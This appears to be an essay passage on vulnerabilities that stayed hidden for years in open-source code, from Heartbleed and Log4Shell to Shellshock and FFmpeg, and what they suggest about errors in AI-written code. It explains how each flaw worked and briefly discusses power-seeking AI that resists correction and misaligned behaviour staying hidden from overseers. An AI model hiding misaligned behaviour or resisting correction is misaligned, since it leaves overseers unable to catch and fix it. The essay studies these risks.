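# Long-Dormant Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software and What They Suggest About Errors in AI-Written Code

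## What a dormant vulnerability is and why its age matters

A vulnerability is a bug, or programming error, that an attacker could use, for instance to read private data or take control of a machine. Most bugs harm nobody. A dormant vulnerability is one in released code that the code's maintainers have not yet noticed. The software can still do everything its users want for years. Heartbleed and Log4Shell, two famous cases, both went unnoticed for years in free, public code that much of the internet relied on.

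The age of a dormant flaw matters for two reasons. The longer it goes unrepaired, the more time attackers have to find and exploit it, and the more new products can incorporate the flawed code. A flaw that lasts ten years is also evidence that a decade of reading, testing and daily use was not enough to find it. AI systems now write a growing share of the world's code and also search code for flaws, so it has become useful to know how well the older ways of checking code worked.

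### How code enters an open-source project

Open-source software has a licence that lets anyone read, copy, change and share its source code, the text that programmers write. A project usually keeps its code in a version control system such as git, which stores the code's history as a series of commits, each recording one change with its author and date. Contributors usually write, discuss and test a change in private copies of the code, and when it is ready someone merges it into the main branch, the copy that the project treats as current (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, 2022). The maintainers, who decide which changes enter the project, publish a numbered release from time to time, and most users run a release.

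In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change before it is merged. In a large project several people may comment on the change, but in a small one the author may be the only person able to judge it. Reviewers mostly look at a list of the lines that the author added and removed, so they can spot a wrong line much more easily than a safety check that the author forgot to write.

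Much of this code consists of libraries, which are pieces of software that other programs use for particular jobs. Encryption, compression and image decoding are hard to get right and tedious to rewrite, so programmers use free libraries for them. Libraries also use other libraries, so a company can ship code from projects nobody there has heard of. As a result, a few libraries, such as OpenSSL, which encrypts traffic, and Log4j, which records what a program does, have become part of a large share of the world's systems. A mistake in a library like these is a mistake in thousands of products, though one repair fixes all of them once their owners install it.

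### From the flawed change to the patched machine

A flaw begins with the commit that introduces it. Later, somebody finds it, perhaps a maintainer, an outside researcher or a criminal. Disclosure then makes it public, usually under a CVE number, its identifier in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The project publishes a fix, but the danger ends only when the owners of all the affected machines have installed it. The security writer Bruce Schneier introduced the name "window of exposure" for this whole span.

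Alexopoulos and colleagues stress that any of these stages can be long, short or missing. If a researcher reports a flaw privately, the maintainers can release the fix when they disclose the flaw, so attackers get no period in which the flaw is public but has no fix. Some software makers, more often those of proprietary software, fix a flaw silently and never disclose it. If a criminal finds a flaw first, it is still dormant in the sense used here, because the maintainers do not know about it.

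The lifetime of a flaw, from here on, means the time from the commit that introduced it to the commit that fixed it. Alexopoulos and colleagues use the same definition. It leaves out the time that users take to install the fix. Suppose a programmer's change of January 2018 omits a check, a researcher reports the omission in June 2022, the maintainers commit a fix in July 2022, and a hospital installs the new version in March 2023. The lifetime is four and a half years. The hospital's further eight months are a problem of updating, and no amount of better reviewing would shorten them. (Dormancy proper ended in June 2022, when the maintainers heard of the flaw, so the lifetime overstates it slightly.)

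Some vulnerabilities have more complicated histories, and the definition needs rules for them. One CVE may cover several mistakes, as CVE-2019-10207 does for missing checks in the Linux drivers for Bluetooth hardware from several manufacturers. The five commits responsible span eight years. A flaw may also disappear and return. CVE-2017-18174, another Linux flaw, dates from 2015. About a year later a programmer removed it while tidying the code, without marking the change as a security fix. A new feature brought it back six months after that, and a proper fix followed within a month. Alexopoulos and colleagues count from the earliest commit at fault to the last fixing commit, so they treat this flaw's lifetime as unbroken from 2015 to the final fix. They do this because many organisations run "stable" versions that receive only critical repairs, and an accidental repair that nobody labelled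 as a security fix is unlikely to reach them.

They also date each change by its commit rather than by the day it reached the main branch. The two dates differ by about 20 days on average, which hardly matters when vulnerabilities last for years.

### Why a security flaw can stay silent

Users notice and report ordinary bugs, such as an upside-down photograph or a wrong total, but a security flaw may produce no symptoms.

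An integer overflow occurs when a calculation produces a number too large for the space set aside to store it. For example, a program that displays pictures might reserve one byte of memory for each dot before it loads a picture. It multiplies the width by the height and stores the product as a 32-bit number, which can be at most 4,294,967,295. The product is correct for any photograph from an ordinary camera. But if an attacker makes a file with a stated width of 65,536 and a stated height of 65,537, the true product is 4,295,032,832, which does not fit, so the stored number wraps round like an old car's odometer to 65,536. The program reserves 65,536 bytes and begins to write more than four billion, overwriting whatever lies next in memory with contents the attacker chose.

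Millions of people could use that viewer for ten years without opening a file that triggers the overflow. Their experience is good evidence that the program displays pictures but almost no evidence about the overflow, because the files they open are all ordinary pictures, unlike the attacker's. The project's own tests tend to have the same gap, since programmers mostly write tests for what a program should do.

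Fuzzing addresses this gap directly. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs, such as an image with absurd dimensions, and watches for crashes. But someone has to set it up for each program, and it works best on mistakes that cause a crash, unlike a flaw that lets a stranger log in without a password.

Commercial pressure does little to uncover dormant vulnerabilities either. In the discussion under *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that businesses track revenue in detail and would quickly notice if bad software drove customers away. Another, a programmer, replied that firms fix bugs to the extent that they can measure what each one costs, so they monitor payment and registration pages closely and much else poorly. That is one programmer's impression, but it fits dormant vulnerabilities well, because they cost the software's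 owner nothing measurable until somebody exploits them.

### Linus's law

The classic reason for expecting open-source code to be safe comes from Eric Raymond, a programmer who studied how Linus Torvalds ran the Linux project in the 1990s. In his essay *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond wrote "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and named this Linus's law. His longer version is more careful, claiming that with a large enough base of testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly characterise almost every problem and the fix will be obvious to someone.

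Raymond argued that more users find more bugs because they strain the program in more ways and bring different tools and habits to debugging. They can also work in parallel with little coordination, so extra debuggers do not get in each other's way as extra developers do. He cited Linux as evidence, arguing that if the law were false, a system that complex, with so many people changing it, should at some point have collapsed under deep bugs that nobody had found.

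The standard objection is that making code public doesn't mean anyone reads it. Reading unfamiliar code for hidden mistakes is slow and mostly unpaid, and each company that adopts a popular library can assume that others have checked it. A library with millions of users may have only a couple of people who know its code.

Another difficulty is that Raymond's users find bugs mainly by running into them, and read the code afterwards to learn what went wrong. Nobody runs into the overflow in the picture viewer, because ordinary photographs don't trigger it. If ten times as many users opened ten times as many ordinary photographs, the flaw would be no easier to find. Torvalds objected to Raymond's first wording on a related ground. He said that the person who finds a problem and the person who understands it are often different, and that "finding it is the bigger challenge."

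The law is also hard to refute as stated, because any long-lived flaw can count as proof that there were too few eyeballs. It is easier to check a claim about how long flaws last with the reviewers and users that real projects have.

### Mistakes that nobody defends

An argument in the literature on AI risk relies on a similar confidence. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contrasts the passive damage from a plane crash or nuclear meltdown with the damage from a power-seeking AI system, which would work against the people trying to stop it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, Carlsmith writes, but it "isn't *trying* to not get cleaned up". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes the same contrast with oil spills. The contrast is reassuring about AI systems without persistent goals of their own, since their errors may do harm but nothing resists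 the people who try to correct them. Carlsmith also argues that if a system will not try to keep its power when people intervene, it is harder to see why they would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) distinguish misalignment from mistakes in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. A misaligned AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, while a system that makes a mistake does not know that its outputs will cause harm. The researchers argue that when there is no adversary, standard engineering practices such as testing "can drastically reduce risks" and should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. They therefore leave mistakes out of the rest of the paper, after naming some remedies, such as releasing a system in stages and avoiding its use where the stakes are extreme.

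Heartbleed had nothing defending it either, yet it survived for years in critical systems, as did Log4Shell. Zachary Pruckowski, a commenter on the same LessWrong post, made this point in reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who had written that almost all computer systems today are very well tested against their owners' goals. Pruckowski concluded that a misaligned behaviour could plausibly stay hidden through a few versions of an AI system too.

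The reply is partly right. To correct a mistake, someone must notice it, understand it, write a repair and get the repair installed. When no one defends the mistake, the later steps are easier, but noticing it is helped much less, and Torvalds thought that was the harder part. An oil slick is a poor comparison because anyone can see it. Vulnerabilities also have an adversary of a sort. Although the flaw itself does not resist discovery, an attacker who finds it has good reason to keep quiet and can choose the one input that testing left out.

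Shah and colleagues, however, make a weaker claim than the one the reply attacks. They are concerned with harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, and they concede that ordinary safety practice has kept human mistakes below that level partly because the level is so high. Neither Heartbleed nor Log4Shell came near that level, but both are evidence against the more everyday belief that people will find undefended mistakes fairly soon.

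Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute describe a general form of this worry in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which is about AI agents that do research on making later AI systems safe. They argue that even agents that pursue no hidden objective could produce systematic errors that nobody detects. Training on human approval would concentrate an agent's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, and agents that share weights and training data would tend to make the same errors.

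They also concede that in most domains, later work or the behaviour of real systems reveals missed errors. This works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. They expect it to fail in their own field because an error there could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone catches it. One of their examples of a task with clear success criteria is writing code for an experiment, which suggests that software errors should be relatively easy to find and correct. Most bugs are, but this is less clear for vulnerabilities, because a program can pass every test of what it should do and still contain one.

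### What the base rate would measure

Two vulnerabilities that are famous for having lasted so long cannot show how common long-lived vulnerabilities are. That requires a base rate, which is the frequency of an outcome across a class of similar cases. Forecasters consult the base rate before looking at the details of any one case. If an airline cancels 3% of flights on a route, the base rate of cancellation for tomorrow's flight is 3%, before anyone looks at the weather.

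The reference class here is unintended flaws in released, public code that people use and at least sometimes review. It excludes back doors, which someone plants on purpose and has a motive to hide. The base rate is a curve, S(t) = P(T > t), the share of flaws whose lifetime T exceeds t years. If S(1) were 0.2, maintainers would fix four flaws in five within a year, and people who expect quick correction would be right about most flaws. If instead S(5) were 0.4, two flaws in five would last more than five years even though nobody was hiding them.

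Such a curve would give a starting estimate for honest mistakes in AI-written code, meaning code a model wrote, whether or not a person then read it. The estimate would apply only to the extent that AI systems make the same kinds of mistakes as people and the effort spent looking for them stays the same. The curve is also harder to draw than it looks, because a flaw that nobody has found has no known lifetime and so is missing from every count.

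## Heartbleed and Log4Shell

OpenSSL and Log4j keep public histories, so the lifetimes of these two flaws are easy to work out. Heartbleed lasted 828 days, from 31 December 2011 to 7 April 2014. Log4Shell lasted 3,062 days, from 18 July 2013 to 5 December 2021.

### The heartbeat and the missing check

The TLS protocol encrypts traffic between a browser and a website, among many other uses. Setting up a TLS connection takes time, so it can be useful to keep an idle one open. *Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012) defines the heartbeat extension, which lets either end check that the other is still there without repeating the setup. One end sends a short message and the other sends the same text back.

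A heartbeat request contains the text to return and a number giving the length of that text. If a browser sends the word "bird" with a stated length of 4, the server stores the message, copies four bytes starting from the "b", and sends them back. Suppose an attacker instead sends "bird" with a stated length of 65,535, the largest number that fits in the two bytes set aside for it. OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the size of the message it had received, so it copied and returned 65,535 bytes. The first four were "bird", and the rest were whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include another visitor's password or part of the server's secret key. The attacker could send the request repeatedly and collect up to 64 kilobytes each time.

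The repair is a short check that discards any message whose stated length is more than the message could hold. *The Heartbleed Bug*, by engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company that found the flaw separately from Google, stresses that this was a programming mistake and that the protocol's design was sound. *Attack of the week OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014), a cryptographer's post on Cryptography Engineering, remarks that the attack "doesn't require any interesting crypto". Expertise in ciphers would have been little help in spotting the flaw, because a reviewer needed only the habit of distrusting a number that comes from outside.

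As with the overflow in the picture viewer, ordinary use never triggered the flaw, because normal software sends the true length. Even a request with a false length usually left the server running, because reading too much memory does not normally crash a program. A fuzzer that checked only for crashes could therefore have sent thousands of false lengths without detecting the flaw, unless someone had paired it with a tool that flags every out-of-bounds read.

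### One author and one reviewer

Robin Seggelmann, a German graduate student who co-wrote the heartbeat standard with two others, wrote the code as an unpaid volunteer. Stephen Henson, an OpenSSL core developer, reviewed it and added it to the project at 22:59 UTC on New Year's Eve 2011. Henson's commit, *Support for TLS/DTLS heartbeats* (2011), includes the line "Reviewed by: steve".

The date probably doesn't fully explain the missing check, because the same two people returned to the feature on a Monday afternoon eight weeks later and still didn't add it. Henson committed Seggelmann's repair under the title *Fix padding bugs in Heartbeat support* (Henson, 2012). It corrected real mistakes in how the new code handled padding, the filler that follows the text in a heartbeat message. OpenSSL released the feature in version 1.0.1 on 14 March 2012.

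Schneier (2014), in *The Human Side of Heartbleed*, wrote that thousands of large companies used OpenSSL for free and none took the time to review the code after its release. But Steve Marquess, who managed the OpenSSL Software Foundation's money, had written that April, in an essay carried by Zeus News, that plenty of security researchers had gone over OpenSSL "with a fine tooth comb" and that any of them would have been proud to find this bug. Neither man offers evidence about who had read the heartbeat code. Both could be right about the people they had in mind, since a researcher interested in ciphers may have had little reason to look at a feature for keeping connections open.

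Marquess also said that the foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations and had never taken in more than $1 million in a year from all sources. Most of its income came from contract work at $250 an hour, and about $100,000 of signed contracts had not been started because no qualified developer had time. Henson was the only member of the team without a full-time job elsewhere. With very few exceptions, customers paid for particular features or for support, not for code review or general maintenance.

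The magazine ACM Queue calculated that the donations would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time each year, for more than half a million lines of code. At Marquess's own rate, they would buy eight hours. The comparison understates the project's resources because contract income also supported the developers, but few customers were paying anyone to reread old code.

Afterwards, about 200 people donated roughly $9,000 within a week or so. An industry fund run by the Linux Foundation later paid Henson and his colleague Andy Polyakov to work on OpenSSL and funded the team's first meeting in 15 years, according to the Linux Foundation's *Answering the call for Werner Kochs everywhere*. A programmer named Mike Bland wrote a test for the heartbeat code, dated 12 April 2014, five days after the fix. Laurie added it to OpenSSL in *Merge branch 'mbland-heartbeat-test-1.0.2' into OpenSSL_1_0_2-stable*.

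### Two finders in two weeks

Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, found the flaw around 21 March 2014 while reading the source code, and reported it to OpenSSL on 1 April. He called the work "laborious" in the interview retold in Kogonuso's *How Google engineer Neel Mehta uncovered the Heartbleed security bug* (2014). Codenomicon's engineers found the flaw on 3 April while improving a commercial tool that tests running systems for weaknesses, including leaks of private data. They reported it to Finland's national cyber security centre, where Eronen (2014), in *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160*, confirmed that they had found it independently. OpenSSL (2014) published the fix and an advisory on 7 April, describing the flaw as "a missing bounds check".

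So one group found Heartbleed by reading code and another by testing, which suggests that it was not especially well hidden. Schneier called the timing an odd coincidence. If people found the bug at random, at a steady average rate of once every 828 days, the chance of a second discovery within 13 days of the first would be about 1.6%. It seems more likely that attention had shifted to TLS code. Apple had fixed a serious flaw in its own TLS code that February, and Codenomicon's engineers list that flaw, along with one in another TLS library, among those their improved tool could detect.

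Another possibility is that somebody had found Heartbleed earlier and kept quiet. Bloomberg reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had used the flaw, and the US government flatly denied that the agency had known of it before it became public. Schneier (2014), in *More on Heartbleed*, accepted that the denial contained no word games. An outsider cannot settle the matter, because the attack leaves nothing abnormal in a server's logs. Codenomicon's engineers said they didn't know whether anyone had abused the flaw, but they pointed out that an attack produces a reply much larger than the request, so anyone who had recorded the raw traffic could in principle have searched for it.

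Because of the dispute, the public record gives only an upper limit on how long the flaw took to find. The dispute does not affect the 828-day figure, which is the time between two commits.

### A log entry that fetches code

A website written in Java might use Log4j to log each failed login along with the user name the visitor typed. Log4j has a feature called lookups, which replaces a placeholder with a value, such as the current date or a server setting. One kind of lookup gets its value through the Java Naming and Directory Interface (JNDI), a standard way for Java programs to fetch named resources from a directory. The directory can be on another machine, and what it returns can include code for the program to run.

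Log4j was dangerous because it looked for placeholders in the messages it logged as well as in the owner's configuration file, and strangers write much of the text in those messages. A visitor could type the right kind of placeholder as a user name, and simply logging that name could make the website contact a server of the visitor's choosing, then load and run code from it.

In July 2013 a developer named Woonsan Ko requested the feature and attached a finished patch. In *JNDI Lookup plugin support*, he explained that he wanted to send each web application's logs to a separate file, and that looking up the destination through JNDI would be "really convenient". He did not mention any risk. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) found that the Log4j team reviewed the patch and committed it on 18 July, one day after the date on the request.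 The Board, a panel of officials and industry specialists, interviewed or sent questions to nearly 80 organisations and individuals.

Ko had asked for lookups "in the configuration", a file that outsiders cannot normally change. The Board called the result unintended functionality, which is fair for the combination of parts, but each part did what its author meant it to do. The maintainers plainly knew that Log4j acted on placeholders in messages, since later releases had a setting to turn that off, according to the advisory posted on Openwall (2021). There was no wrong line to correct, so version 2.15.0 instead turned off lookups in messages by default. A patch that Goers (2021) titled *Disable JNDI by default* soon went further and disabled JNDI unless the owner enabled it.

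This is why testing did so little. Goers's patch edits several existing tests for JNDI lookups. Those tests had passed when the lookups worked, so for eight years a clean run of the test suite was evidence that the vulnerability was present. The patch also adds a test for a disabled lookup, but nobody would have thought to write that one before seeing the feature as dangerous.

Log4j's developers told the Board that automated security testing would not have caught the flaw, though an extensive audit might have. They were defending their own project, but the way the flaw works supports their claim. Random text almost never contains a valid placeholder, since seven random printable characters would match its opening less than once in a trillion tries. Modern fuzzers improve those odds by building up such sequences piece by piece, but a fuzzer that produced a placeholder would trigger only a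 request to another machine and an ordinary log entry, with no crash for it to detect. Tools that trace outside text to dangerous operations might have done better if someone had configured them to treat a JNDI lookup as dangerous.

### The warnings that nobody connected

As with the padding repair in OpenSSL, Log4j's developers returned to the flawed JNDI lookup code to fix a particular problem. Apache's *JIRA report*, a list of issues in the project's tracker, includes a complaint that JNDI lookups failed on Android phones because Android lacked a component they needed. The developers had resolved it by version 2.0.1.

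Outside the project, the risks of JNDI became public knowledge. The Board lists a presentation from 2015 and further research from 2017 and 2019. Most directly, it lists a 2016 talk at the Black Hat security conference that showed how attackers could run their own code through JNDI lookups. Log4j was a very popular library, so many people in the field must have known something about both it and the risks of JNDI, but no one reported the connection until more than five years after that talk.

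The Board concluded that a focused review by someone experienced with JNDI's security implications could have identified the flaw in 2013, and that the volunteers had no resources for one. That may be right, but it is easier to say in hindsight, because all the warnings the Board lists came after July 2013. A reviewer at the time would have had to work out the danger without them. The case for blaming review is stronger from August 2016, when the technique was public and the code was still there to read.

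### Ten days in December, and the years after

Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, reported the flaw to Apache by email on 24 November 2021, according to the Board. Alibaba Cloud's *Security Advisory on Apache Log4j 2 RCE Vulnerability (CVE-2021-44228)* (2021) dates the company's report to 9 December. The Board's date is better supported, because Apache's developers were already reviewing code for a fix on 29 November.

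They did that work in public, as open-source projects usually do, and committed the fix on 5 December. On 9 December a Chinese security company posted about the flaw on the messaging service WeChat, with a partly obscured screenshot of an attack. The Board thought it reasonable to suppose that the company had worked out the flaw from Apache's trial release, but could not verify this. Apache moved the official release up to 10 December. Five days after the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempted attacks per second. As researchers examined Log4j more closely, they reported four more vulnerabilities before the end of the year.

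The evidence about use before disclosure is better for Log4Shell than for Heartbleed, because the Board examined classified material as well as industry data. The earliest activity it found began on 1 December, and the company that observed this activity judged it consistent with someone testing Chen's demonstration. The Board found no other confirmed use before the disclosure, which is reassuring but not conclusive, since many organisations do not keep records that would reveal such attacks.

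Repairing everything that depended on Log4j took much longer than repairing Log4j itself. Nearly 7,000 open-source projects used it, and programmers had downloaded it 28.6 million times in the three months to November 2021. Many companies did not know that products they had bought contained it. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours dealing with the flaw, which is about 16 years of work for one person. The government gave civilian agencies two weeks to deal with it, yet in July 2022 the Board found that many organisations had still not fully patched their systems. The Board expects vulnerable copies to remain for "perhaps a decade or longer". This is a judgement, since nobody has a list of Log4j's users, but if it is right, the flaw will last longer after the repair than it did before.

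### What each case suggests about review

Heartbleed is the kind of mistake that code review exists to catch. The error was local, and looking for a missing length check is routine in C, which does not check lengths by itself. Henson, a capable reviewer, read the change and missed it. The obvious remedies are more or better review, through another reader, more paid hours, or a better tool. Any of these might have worked, and in 2014 a reader and a tool each found the bug.

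More reviewers would probably not have caught Log4Shell if they had all checked only whether the feature worked. A reviewer who asked whether the code in Ko's patch was correct would have been right to approve it. To find the vulnerability, a reviewer needed to ask who could write the text that Log4j searched and what a JNDI server could send back. The patch contained only part of the information needed to answer those questions.

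Heartbleed also involved a design question, which was whether OpenSSL needed heartbeats in TLS at all. In a discussion among developers a year later, Salz (2015), in *Patch fixing some heartbeat issues (vs latest git master)*, wrote that he could not see a use for them. Tuexen (2015) replied that the alternative, a similar check built into the internet's basic connection protocol, reacts too slowly. OpenSSL eventually sided with Salz and removed the feature from TLS. In both libraries, a convenience that few machine owners had asked for put millions of machines at risk, and a reviewer who questioned the need for the feature could have prevented the flaw without noticing it.

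### What two famous cases cannot show

Heartbleed and Log4Shell are famous for the harm they threatened. Log4Shell received the maximum severity score of 10, although the Cyber Safety Review Board found less exploitation than many experts had predicted and knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. The two flaws are not famous for their age, but age and fame are connected. A flawed release needs time to spread into thousands of products, so a flaw that maintainers fix within weeks rarely becomes a disaster.

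Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose programmers introduce 1,000 serious flaws, and maintainers fix 900 within a year while the other 100 last for five years or more. Suppose also that one in 1,000 of the short-lived flaws becomes famous, compared with one in 50 of the long-lived ones. On average, 0.9 short-lived flaws and 2 long-lived ones would become famous. Roughly 70% of the famous flaws would be long-lived, although only 10% of all the flaws were.

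The selection may also work in the other direction. As Marquess pointed out, researchers had a lot to gain from finding a flaw in OpenSSL. They had much less to gain from finding one in a library that few people use, so an equally serious flaw there could last longer and never get a name. Two lifetimes, one nearly four times as long as the other, are too little evidence to show which effect is larger.

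The cases also don't show how often reviewers miss flaws. Marquess thought the mystery was why "a few overworked volunteers" had not missed such bugs more often, and he credited OpenSSL with an excellent track record. He may well be right, but he gave no count of the mistakes that Henson and his colleagues had caught. Without that count, Heartbleed could have come from a reviewer who misses one flaw in a hundred or one who misses half of them.

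## Other old flaws and what kept them hidden

Five other flaws each lasted over six years longer than Log4Shell. Like the two famous cases, they cannot show how common old flaws are, because people remember them for their age. But a different reason stands out in each case for why nobody found it sooner.

### Old code put to a new use

Bash is a shell, a program that reads commands and runs them, as a person types them or from a file. When one program starts another, it can pass it a set of environment variables, which are named pieces of text such as the user's preferred language. On 5 August 1989 Brian Fox, who then led Bash's development, added a way for Bash to pass a user's functions, which are named groups of commands, to any further copy of Bash that it started. Bash could now do this by writing a function's definition into an environment variable.

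When the new copy started, it looked at every variable. If a variable's text opened the way a function definition does, Bash passed the whole text to its command interpreter. The interpreter stored the function, as Fox intended, but it also ran any commands that followed the definition. Anyone who controlled the contents of one variable could therefore run commands on the machine. The flaw later became known as Shellshock.

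Bachmeyer (2025) points out in *How to do secure coding and create secure software* that Bash wrote nothing after the definition when it exported a function, so ordinary use never reached the faulty step. The danger came from text supplied by other programs. That must have seemed a remote worry in 1989, because anyone who can set any environment variable can already take over a program in other ways. In *Shellshock*, a detailed reconstruction of the episode, Wheeler (2014) thinks this assumption made the flaw harder to recognise.

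The web made the worry real by letting strangers reach the code. From 1993, web servers began to use the Common Gateway Interface (CGI), in which the server starts a separate program to build a page and passes it the details of the visitor's request in environment variables. The visitor controls much of that text, including the name the browser gives for itself. If Bash ran at any point while the server built the page, the visitor's text went straight to the unchanged code from 1989.

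The new use may not be the whole explanation. In *Thoughts on Shellshock and beyond*, Zalewski (2014) guessed that the flaw had affected Sendmail, a mail server older than Bash, from the start. If he was right, the web only added more ways to reach the flaw.

Bash had an enormous number of users, but *Bash gets shellshocked* (Edge, 2014) describes a project with a single maintainer and a feature that few people used or tested hard. Wheeler had used Bash daily since about 1995 without learning that the feature existed. The manual mentioned it without explaining how it worked. Yet Fox had described the mechanism in a public post in September 1989, down to the characters that Bash looked for. Zalewski, a security researcher, said that the flaw "cropped up in a place where I certainly wouldn't think to look". Fox told Wired that Bash had an impressive ratio of usage to bugs found, but almost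 none of that usage tested this code.

Stéphane Chazelas found the Bash flaw without reading the code. In July 2014, he had reported a different flaw involving environment variables, in a library that most Linux programs use. He later explained that this led him to think about Bash's little-known function feature and imagine the simplest way to build it (Chazelas, 2014). He realised that if Bash's authors had built it that way, it was a serious hole. He checked, and reported it the same day, 12 September 2014.

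The first repair, on 24 September, stopped Bash from running the extra commands but still let the interpreter read text from strangers. Tavis Ormandy of Google found another way to exploit Bash that same day. Researchers soon found four more mistakes in the interpreter, two of which Zalewski found with a fuzzer. Standard tools could find flaws there quickly once someone saw a reason to use them on Bash. A repair on 27 September separated exported functions from ordinary variables, just over 25 years after Fox's change.

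Early press reports dated the flaw to 1992. Bash's maintainer, Ramey (2014), confirmed August 1989 in *when was shellshock introduced*, but only after Chazelas (2014) had quoted him the entry in Bash's old change log. Even for one of the most closely studied flaws, the first estimate of its lifetime was about three years too short.

### A repair that caused a leak

Netfilter is the part of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) that filters network traffic. It keeps a record in memory for each connection. Each record has a reference count, which is the number of places in the kernel that are using it. Code adds one to the count when it starts using a record and subtracts one when it finishes. When the count reaches zero, the kernel frees the memory.

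In August 2006 the developer Patrick McHardy fixed a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever, in the kernel code that lists all current connections. The kernel sends a long list in instalments. When an instalment is full, the code saves its place at the record where it stopped by adding one to that record's count. McHardy's fix removed a subtraction, so if two instalments in a row stopped at the same record, the code added one twice and subtracted it only once. The count could then never return to zero, and the record stayed in memory until the machine restarted.

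Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, traces this history from the kernel's commits. A leaked record does little harm by itself, but on a machine that runs containers (isolated compartments for programs), removing a container can make the kernel wait forever for the record to disappear. Qu doesn't describe an attack that uses the leak, so the leak may be a bug but not strictly a vulnerability.

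Florian Westphal fixed it in August 2025 by adding a check for whether the code had already counted the record. He wrote in the commit message that running one of the kernel's own tests in a loop triggers the leak after about 20 minutes. Qu concludes that nobody had run that sequence in two decades. But people may have triggered the leak now and then without tracing it, since nothing crashes when the mistake happens and an administrator with a stuck container may restart the machine.

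The clue was visible in the change itself, which removed a subtraction but left the matching addition. Qu trained a statistical model on kernel history to flag risky commits, and it gave this one a 72% risk because of that mismatch, although she already knew the commit had introduced a bug when she chose it as an example. A reviewer in 2006 would have been thinking about the deadlock, which the change did fix.

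Some repairs are also too narrow, as Bash's first patch was. In another netfilter case that Qu describes, a developer added a missing check on field lengths in January 2024, noting that he hadn't managed to make the kernel crash without it. A year later, a security researcher found a way round the check.

### Two oversights that needed each other

TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, numbers the bytes it sends so that the receiver can report which ones have arrived. An extension called selective acknowledgement, or SACK, lets the receiver report separate ranges, so the sender can resend only what is missing. OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, added SACK in 1998.

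OpenBSD's kernel keeps a list of holes, which are ranges of bytes that it has sent and the other machine has not yet reported receiving. When a new report arrives, the kernel removes any hole that the reported range fills. If the range starts beyond everything reported so far, the kernel also adds a new hole at the end of the list.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two oversights in this code. First, the kernel checked the end of the reported range but not the start. This is usually harmless, because a report covering bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as one covering bytes 1 to 10. Second, the kernel did not check that the list still contained anything before attaching a new hole. A report that removed the only hole and then added another would make the kernel write to an invalid address and crash. But the start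 of such a report would have to be at or before the start of the hole and also after the highest byte reported so far, which is impossible for an ordinary number.

TCP's sequence numbers, however, are 32 bits long and go round in a circle, so 0 follows 4,294,967,295. The kernel decides which of two numbers comes first by taking the shorter way round. Suppose the circle had only 16 numbers, from 0 to 15, with a hole starting at 2 and a highest reported byte of 5. An attacker sends a range that starts at 11. Going from 2 to 11 takes nine steps forwards or seven backwards, so 11 counts as before 2. Going from 5 to 11 takes six steps forwards or ten backwards, so 11 also counts as after 5. The range therefore meets the supposedly impossible condition of starting both before the hole and after the highest reported byte.

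Genuine numbers lie close together on the circle, so the kernel always compared them correctly. But it didn't check the start of the range, so a stranger could choose a number on the far side and crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP.

A reviewer who noticed either the missing check or the risky step with the list had a sensible reason to ignore it. Finding the vulnerability meant connecting both to a property of the arithmetic that is correct everywhere else in TCP. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic AI model, found the roughly 27-year-old flaw in early 2026 during a search of old code. Carlini and colleagues work for Anthropic and have an interest in showing how much scrutiny the flaw had survived. OpenBSD's reputation makes it likely that careful readers studied this code, but nobody knows how many did.

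### A value that real video never reaches

The same search found a flaw in FFmpeg, a free library that nearly every major video service relies on. The flaw was in the code for H.264, a very common video format. H.264 divides each frame into small square blocks and groups the blocks into slices. To smooth the edge between two blocks, FFmpeg sometimes needs to know whether they belong to the same slice, so it keeps a table of every block's slice number.

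Each entry in the table has 16 bits, enough for the numbers 0 to 65,535. FFmpeg first fills the table with 65,535, a marker for positions that no slice owns yet. The slice counter has 32 bits, and FFmpeg sets no limit on it. Real video has only a handful of slices in each frame, so the counter never gets near the marker. But if an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one is numbered 65,535. When FFmpeg smooths a block from that slice at the edge of the picture, it compares the block's slice number with the marker in the position beyond the edge. Because the two match, FFmpeg treats a block that doesn't exist as a neighbour and writes outside the memory it set aside.

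The marker dates from the 2003 commit that introduced H.264 support, but Carlini and colleagues say it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when someone restructured the code, so they give its age as 16 years. Counting from the earliest commit at fault, as Alexopoulos and colleagues do, could make it about 23. Nobody could exploit the 2003 mistake at the time, and whoever restructured the code in 2010 may have had no reason to examine the marker.

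FFmpeg is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs, and researchers have written papers on how to fuzz libraries like it. Unlike Heartbleed, this flaw causes a crash, so fuzzers probably missed it because it was hard to reach. Fuzzers tend to use small files because the program processes them faster, and even at five bytes a slice, a frame with 65,536 slices would take up more than 300 kilobytes. A fuzzer also gets no sign of progress as the number of slices grows, because the program behaves the same with 60,000 slices as with 600.

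The flaw is not critical. It lets an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

### Code that everyone left to someone else

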